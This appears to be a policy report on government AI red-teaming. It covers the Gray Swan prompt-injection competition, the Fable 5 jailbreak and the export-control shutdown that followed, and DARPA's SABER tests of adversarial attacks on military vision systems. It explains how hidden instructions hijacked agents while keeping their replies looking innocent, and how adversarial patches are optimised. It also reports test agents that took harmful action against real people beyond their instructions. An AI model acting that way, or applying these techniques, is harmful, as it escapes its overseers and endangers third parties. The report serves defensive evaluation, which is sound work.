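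CAISI needs nobody's permission to examine models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's, and it can run as many attacks on them as it can pay for. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June. CAISI and UK AISI also jointly measured the hacking skills of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Measuring what a model can do is a different task from trying to get past its safeguards, but the same staff and computers can be used for both.

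CAISI works with outside organisations to get more done on a small budget. After the government chose the subject, Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, and they answered most of the questions that they themselves identified as potentially dangerous. Contrary to researchers' expectations, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

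According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during purchasing. This may eventually give CAISI more influence than its voluntary agreements do, because a customer can refuse to buy a product it isn't allowed to test.

### The Gray Swan competition

UK AISI and CAISI both helped with the public competition described earlier, in which 464 people hijacked agents based on all 13 of the models they attacked. Gray Swan (2025) ran a larger contest with UK AISI in March and April 2025, in which 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. The later competition lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and tested only attacks that hid instructions in outside material.

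The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools, for example to run an online shop or manage a smart home. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to write, such as a product review, a comment in a program or an advertisement on a web page. The harmful action was always close to what the agent was doing. For instance, the attacker might have to make an agent that was fixing a bug add a security hole to the code. In nearly every scenario, the attack also had to keep the agent's final message to the user looking innocent.

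People successfully attacked even Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks that worked.

Agents with tools were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on records of real coding sessions, resembled the material developers use in safety training. If so, attacks in the other scenarios may have succeeded more often partly because those scenarios were less realistic. There were large exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen, nearly double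 its rate with tools.

More capable models were only slightly more robust. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. These results fit Davies's view that a developer's investment in safeguards matters more than a model's intelligence.

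The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their filters, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that can precede an answer. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance. The rates are probably higher than ordinary criminals would achieve against finished products, but a true upper bound would require the best possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues' work with trained attack software is good reason to think that 464 people over three weeks fell short of that.

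Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and several developers helped write the scenarios. Hiding the models' names from participants can't correct for scenarios that happen to resemble one company's training data. An institute with enough staff to write its own scenarios would remove this possible source of bias.

### Why attacks transferred in only one direction

After the competition, the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two additional ones. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

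Much of this would happen even if attacks differed only in strength. If an attack worked whenever its strength exceeded a model's level of resistance, any attack that beat the most resistant model would also beat all the others. An attack that beat the least resistant model might be barely strong enough to do so, and would usually fail against the others.

Even attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 often failed on weaker models, so models must also differ in their particular weak points. Chance matters too, since a successful attack often failed when the organisers repeated it on the same model.

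Dziemian and colleagues think the strongest attacks also exploit a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which other models are likely to share. Simple tricks work on poorly trained models, but better safety training blocks them, so an attacker has to exploit the more basic weakness to beat a well-trained model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks supports this explanation, since it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

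The evidence for this deeper explanation is limited. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, and a single participant wrote all 63 nearly identical attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately.

Whichever explanation is right, attacks developed against a robust model are worth trying on every other system, including those that testers can reach only briefly. A model that resists attacks collected from weak models has passed a much easier test. The organisers used the difference to decide what was safe to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, and kept the others for controlled use.

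### Turning competition results into automated tests

People had to invent these attacks, but software can repeat and score them. This let the organisers test Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The stored attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it did not.

These percentages depend heavily on which attacks are in the collection. Most came from the less robust models, so the 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 is low partly because many of the attacks were weak. A government team could get a more demanding score by reporting separately on attacks that had succeeded against at least one robust model.

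The records could also give automated searches better starting points. The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies and calculated how often each one worked. An attacker model could start with the strategies that worked against similar agents, write variations and keep the best, as the search programs described earlier do. CAISI and UK AISI received the full data, and CAISI says it will use them to improve its security measurements. To let other researchers run new attacks against the same agents, the organisers also released the scenarios, but they withheld most of the original attacks.

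A stored collection loses value quickly, though. Each company that took part received the attacks on its own models and can train against them. Samvelyan and colleagues found with Llama 2 that a model retrained to resist old attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. Max Fenkell, who handles government relations at Scale, made a similar case to FedScoop for giving governments tests that are new to the models.

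Gray Swan repeats the competition with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists a round in late 2025 and five more between early 2026 and August of that year, with both institutes as partners. The organisers of the earlier contest similarly kept adding people's attacks to benchmarks and live rankings, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A standing team could run the stored attacks on every new version of a model and use each competition to find out what its software had missed.

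### What is missing for classified and military systems

For commercial models, UK AISI already has most of what a standing capability needs. It has a long-term budget, specialist staff, its own testing software and early access to important models. Its main weakness is that this access depends on companies' goodwill. CAISI has a wider formal remit, which includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems, but much less money and no law to protect it. Neither institute's published mandate includes the power to stop a release, although both were involved in the Fable 5 episode, in which a government order took a commercial model offline.

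Classified systems are a bigger problem. CAISI's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations". It can work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests, but those agencies would probably have to provide the secure networks, the secret data and many of the cleared staff. UK AISI has closer ties to the intelligence world. Adam Beaumont, its director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's public work concerns commercial and openly available models, but any classified tests would be missing from its website, so outsiders can't tell from its public record whether it does them.

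Some of the institutes' skills would carry over to military AI. An intelligence analyst's AI assistant, for example, may have to read captured documents or foreign websites, where an enemy can hide instructions. CAISI's hijacking tests address almost exactly this risk. UK AISI has also worked on backdoors, in a data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. But armed forces also use AI to recognise vehicles and interpret sensor data, and neither institute has published comparable attacks on such systems.

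Secrecy would also rule out some of the institutes' most productive methods. An agency cannot invite hundreds of strangers to attack a classified system, and it may not want to tell a commercial supplier exactly how an attack works. It would need more cleared testers or better attack software to replace the public testers. It could still reuse attacks from public competitions, especially those that worked against the most robust models.

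Any such team would also need a secure testing environment. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their instructions. The institute stopped its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its tests with support from the NCSC. By 1 October the institute was ready to resume most of its testing.

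## The Fable 5 order: a government acts on one jailbreak report

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to withdraw a model, but in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, and officials, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about how much harm it could do.

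### From launch to return

Anthropic launched one model in two versions on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that pass most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software.

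Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

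Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export either version to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere.

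US export law treats giving a technology to a non-citizen inside the country as an export (Fortune, 2026), so the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the administration's real aim was to block everyone.

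Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bringing back the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the government mainly cared who was using the model, since officials can vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

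On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July. Some accounts wrongly give the date of its return as 18 June, but four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that day about the model's "continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These accounts may have confused the date with the length of the shutdown, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives as 18 days.

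### What testers had found before the launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two layers of protection against hacking. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the second layer partly on attacks from its own automated red-teaming.

Most testers tried to get the model to carry out a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Some testers attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself:

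| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt one attack, and about five more on another | One attack on the Firefox browser, and jailbreaks for some simpler tasks |
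| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, and partial success on longer tasks |

The bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, are less reassuring than they look because participants had no direct programming access to the model and so could not run highly automated attacks. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, they also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

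UK AISI made the most progress. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, an extended version sometimes got the model to take several steps of an attack, but the team could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. The institute called these interim results from a short test of an unfamiliar kind, and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models. They therefore can't be compared with the roughly six hours the same team took to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

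UK AISI was still developing its attack when Anthropic released the model, and Anthropic disclosed this at launch. Anthropic had also said that it expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable. But its 12 June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak left out how much progress UK AISI had made in about two days.

ALICE, another outside tester, could not get the model to complete any of the tasks, but found that the safeguards were inconsistent on borderline requests that could serve either attack or defence. Amazon's jailbreak worked on this kind of request, so ALICE's result, though less prominent, came closest to predicting the trouble.

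### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she said she was not paid for the review. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report.

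By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a fix works.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this differently, saying that the model identified a number of flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two descriptions are compatible because a script that tests a fix often tries to trigger the flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to trigger it in unpatched copies.

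### Why the parties disagreed

The administration's case starts with what the underlying model can do. In a test that used known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. UK AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using these abilities.

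Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the model. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If officials had good evidence of that, their hurry is understandable, because a government can restore access to a model within days but can't undo a successful attack on a power grid.

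Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. Testing the technique on flaws that a weak model can find doesn't show whether it also unlocks abilities that only the strong model has. That would require testing it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published supporting results all concern the flaws in Amazon's report.

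Moussouris went further and denied that this was a jailbreak. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argues that no one can remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at defence. Mozilla, for example, used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws, which it then fixed in a single version of Firefox, according to Stokel-Walker. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

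She is right that the requests were ordinary defensive work, but an attacker with a copy of someone else's code can send the same request as its maintainer, so the innocent wording doesn't show whether the technique is dangerous. The danger depends on how much more Fable 5 would reveal than the tools attackers already have, and the public evidence doesn't include a test of this.

Both the government and Anthropic had a stake in the dispute. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to call the finding minor.

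### The repair, and what a 99% block rate measures

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore still get much the same result, since the classifier mainly withholds whatever extra ability Fable 5 would have added.

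The block rate covers one known technique, but an attacker is free to choose another. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the success rates of all the techniques an attacker knows, the attacker's best chance on a single attempt is

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ).

Suppose Amazon's technique works 80% of the time, and a second technique, which the developer hasn't discovered, works 60% of the time. The repair cuts the success rate of Amazon's technique to 1% but leaves the second at 60%. The developer would report a 99% block rate whether or not the second technique existed.

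The difference can be large, as it was for the Llama 2 model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained and then attacked with a new search. Fable 5 may well do better than that small model, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it. To measure the effect of the repair, testers would need to run new attacks on both the old and new safeguards, with the same goals and budget, and compare how long each lasted.

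CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say how long the researchers spent, which attacks they tried or how often those attacks succeeded, so the verdict is hard to compare with UK AISI's account. Since the verdict covers the original safeguards too, CAISI apparently did not regard Amazon's finding as proof that they were weak, which makes the shutdown harder to justify on technical grounds.

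Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Before the repair, its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Moussouris had predicted the increase, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she points out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work.

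Because attackers are rare, even a small error rate affects many legitimate users. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 from attackers, and a classifier catches 99 of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, or about 100 for every malicious request it stops. That many wrongful blocks could be justified to prevent a serious attack, but not to withhold an answer that other models give freely.

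### How to judge a reported jailbreak

Anthropic pointed out that AI companies have no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it.

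The dispute over Fable 5 suggests five questions, most of which overlap with that draft:

| Question | Public evidence on Amazon's technique | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| How broad is it? | It revealed flaws and, in one case, a way to exploit one | Try it on other stages of an attack |
| How reliably does it work? | No success rate from before the repair | Repeat it many times on varied code |
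| How much skill does it take? | A simple request, followed by several steps by hand | Time people with different levels of experience |
| What does it add to other tools? | Nothing, for the flaws in the report | Use flaws that only the strongest models can find |
| What would a repair cost legitimate users? | More blocked requests in routine coding | Count them, and compare the substitute answers |

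The four criteria in Anthropic's draft don't include the last question. It is more about how to respond to a jailbreak than how severe the jailbreak is, but a government needs the answer before it demands a fix. If a jailbreak is minor and expensive to block, monitoring for misuse may be the better response.

The draft also leaves open how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could decide the outcome. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. One jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools (0), helps with a moderate range of attacks (0.5), and is very easy to use (1) and obtain (1). Another unlocks powerful new abilities (1) for every kind of attack (1), but takes rare skill to use (0.3) and is hard to obtain (0.2). Both average 0.625, although the first gives attackers nothing new. Multiplying the scores corrects this by reducing the first jailbreak's score to 0, but it also reduces the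 second's to only 0.06.

That low score might be reasonable if the expected attackers are ordinary criminals, but it would be badly wrong for a foreign intelligence agency, which employs people with rare skills. A useful scale therefore has to specify the attacker and give skill and availability much less weight when the attacker is a state.

Based on the public evidence, Amazon's technique resembles the first jailbreak. UK AISI's unfinished attack, which Anthropic had mentioned on launch day, could have become something like the second. If officials were worried about foreign intelligence agencies, UK AISI's work deserved more of their attention than Amazon's report did.

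### What a standing test team could have changed

The government already had a test team in CAISI, and Anthropic says it worked with the US government to red-team Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is less clear what evidence officials had when they issued the order. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and asked whether other public models had the same ability.

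Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, answered some of these concerns at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

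A team with ready access to the leading models could have checked at least part of Anthropic's claim before the order went out. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Running a simple technique on a handful of known flaws with several models should take hours. Testing it on flaws that only the strongest models can find might take days, and the technique might or might not have worked. If it had, the case for the order would have been much stronger, and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model would have looked reckless.

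It is doubtful that officials would have acted differently. Technical evidence clearly had some influence, since Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after the order and the controls ended once the company had a fix. But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without its hacking safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 gave those users no new abilities, so it cannot explain why they lost access.

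Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, and no test result could have settled that complaint. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that they objected to a "lack of seriousness" in how the company handled the release.

A standing team would therefore probably have improved the evidence, and it might have shortened the shutdown by telling Anthropic early what a repair had to achieve. It could not have prevented the order by itself. The law would also have to require officials to obtain the team's findings before acting, and the team would need enough political independence to report that a finding is minor when its superiors disagree.

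Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. An executive order issued on 2 June, a week before the launch, had already called for a voluntary system in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department can restrict a model if they don't take part, so the system may not be voluntary in practice.

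## DARPA's SABER programme: testing military AI in the field

Testers could attack Fable 5 from a desk, but an enemy attacking a self-driving military vehicle has to reach it through its cameras, radio links or training data, usually outdoors and without the owner's help. Nobody knows how well such attacks would work on a battlefield. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, set up a two-year programme called SABER to find out. The agency invited bids in March 2025 through *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

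### Why laboratory results were not enough

According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate an AI system if they controlled its input. Later experiments covered printed patches, poisoned training data and the theft of models. Most gave the attacker near-perfect control of the input, and many assumed that the attacker already had the model's weights. A real enemy would have to steal the weights or do without them, then make the attack work against a moving camera in bad light. DARPA therefore regards the published success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question how close a real attack would come to them.

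The Pentagon also had no settled way to test AI systems' security. In slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) compared the six phases of the Pentagon's cyber testing with what existed for AI. Cyber testers work out the security requirements, map the ways in and look for weaknesses with the developer's help. They then attack the system during development and test it twice under operational conditions, first with its owners' cooperation and then as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian found only early, mostly conceptual versions of the first three phases and no equivalent of the last three. The Pentagon also lacked suitable tools, attack procedures, test ranges and rules for certifying an AI red team.

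Nathaniel Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training process around it. He also said industry was red-teaming language models but not the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

SABER covers only those older kinds of AI, which interpret data instead of generating it, for example by picking out a vehicle in a camera image. It leaves out the language models and agents that UK AISI and CAISI test. The programme tests ground vehicles and helicopter-style drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

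### What the red team may do

DARPA sorts the red team's techniques into four groups. Physical techniques change what the sensors see, for instance with a printed patch on a material that resists glare. Adversarial AI techniques determine which pattern to print. Cyber techniques break into computers to steal a model's weights or tamper with its training data. Electronic warfare uses directed energy, such as radio signals, to interfere with sensors. Bastian claims in his slides that nobody had yet combined all four. In a combined attack, the red team might steal the weights, use them to design a patch, print it and leave it on the vehicle's route.

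SABER's red teams must attack through the AI. They may break in and alter the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but they may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the programme focused on the part of the system that existing cyber tests miss. An enemy would use whichever route was easier, so a vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to stop.

The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, and nobody plants a way in for it. However, in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA promises experiments at several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which apparently means the attackers cannot even query the model. Comparing the levels would show how much protection secrecy gives. If an attack works nearly as well without the weights, guarding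 them more closely will not help much. Bidders asked whether the vehicle's developers would definitely train on data the red team had poisoned (the next section covers poisoned models). DARPA did not guarantee this, which is realistic because an enemy would have no guarantee either.

### Two exercises and a score

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, which it calls SABER-OpX:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
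|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drones |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and thermal imaging |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, a government team attacks with existing tools to set a baseline. Contractors supply new tools for the other three, and one contractor combines them into a single reusable toolkit, which DARPA describes as a key output. DARPA hopes to pass the results to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an army office that simulates threats, among others. It is not paying for defences, although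 the red team will tell the developers what it finds.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

E = 1 / (aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so P is 0.5 if an attack halves the vehicle's speed. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and can differ between the exercises. DARPA wants E to rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

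The score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose all three are equal, and an attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5) with T = 0.4 and C = 0.3. The denominator is then 0.4, and E is 2.5. A red team that made no attack would have P = 1 and no time or cost, so it would score higher, at 3. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the attack scores about 2.1 and making no attack scores 1.25. Equal weights would also let the red team reach the 40% target by halving its time and costs, without slowing the vehicle more. A published score would therefore be hard to interpret without the weights and the value of P.

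The slides also contain a mistake in the drone calculation. They divide the failure rate by the success rate, which would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved. The solicitation's definition of P avoids this.

### Contracts but no public results

At least three companies have contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, though there may be others.

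The programme seems to have started late. DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the Lockheed contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts. If February 2026 was the first month, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026.

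Web searches up to December 2026 found no reports or results from any of the experiments. This is weak evidence about how they went, because much of the work is secret, everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication. For now, the best public evidence from SABER is its design.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

An image classifier turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. To make it mislabel an image x whose true label is y, an attacker looks for a change d that does the following:

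maximise L(x + d, y), with no pixel changing by more than a set amount.

L measures how wrong the classifier is. Training adjusts the model's weights to make L smaller, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to make L larger. As in gradient search on a language model, the gradient shows which changes would increase L. Since a pixel can become very slightly brighter or darker, the software can adjust all the pixels at once, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

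A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If every change goes in the helpful direction, the score moves by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. The optimised pattern moves it a hundred times as far, although a person might not notice either.

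The attack's strength depends on each change landing on the pixel the attacker calculated it for. If the picture shifts by a few pixels, many of the changes line up with the wrong weights, and the effect falls towards that of random noise. Real classifiers are less sensitive to position than this one, but the same problem explains much of the difference between how well attacks work in the laboratory and in the field.

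### What distance, light, motion and extra sensors do

An enemy cannot edit the pixels inside a camera without breaking into it. The usual alternative is to change the scene, for example with stickers like those that fooled a road-sign classifier. Such a patch can use strong colours because it covers only a small area, but the camera still has to capture it well enough for it to work.

Cameras capture less of a patch's detail from further away. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,000 pixels wide, a patch half a metre across is about 43 pixels wide at 10 metres and only four at 100 metres, too few to show a pattern that relies on fine texture. Viewing the patch from the side makes it look narrower, and glare or dusk changes its colours, which the printer may already have reproduced inaccurately.

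Motion blurs the picture and gives the detector more chances to be right. Suppose a patch fools the detector in 90% of single frames, but the vehicle reacts only to an error that lasts ten frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the attack would succeed only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would probably be higher.

Attackers can prepare for some of this. Instead of optimising the pattern for one picture, they can simulate many combinations of distance, angle and light, each written as t, and

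maximise the average of L(t(x + d), y) over all of them.

This usually produces a bolder pattern that works in more conditions but is easier for a person to spot. DARPA plans to test how well the red team can keep its attacks from being noticed. The accuracy of the simulation will also limit how well the pattern works.

Using several sensors can stop a printed pattern completely, because ink that confuses a camera doesn't change the distance lidar measures with its laser. How much this helps depends on how the vehicle combines the two. Suppose an attack fools the camera 70% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time, independently. To hide an obstacle that either sensor can reveal, the enemy has to fool both, which happens 7% of the time. But if the enemy wants the vehicle to stop for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle stops when either sensor reports one, the attack works 1 − 0.3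 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, slightly more often than against the camera alone. That is relevant to SABER's first exercise, in which the red team only has to slow the vehicle down.

### From a wrong label to a failed mission

Suppose an enemy leaves an altered object beside a road used by a self-driving supply vehicle. The pattern survives the field conditions 60% of the time. When it does, it misleads the detector 70% of the time. When the detector is wrong, the vehicle stops or changes course 50% of the time, because its other sensors often overrule the camera. The chance that the object changes what the vehicle does is

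0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%.

A laboratory test of the model would measure only the 70%. Anyone who took that as the risk to the mission would overstate it more than threefold and might spend money on the wrong repair. If engineers made the vehicle check with its lidar before reacting, and this cut the last figure from 50% to 10%, the overall risk would fall to 4.2% without any change to the model.

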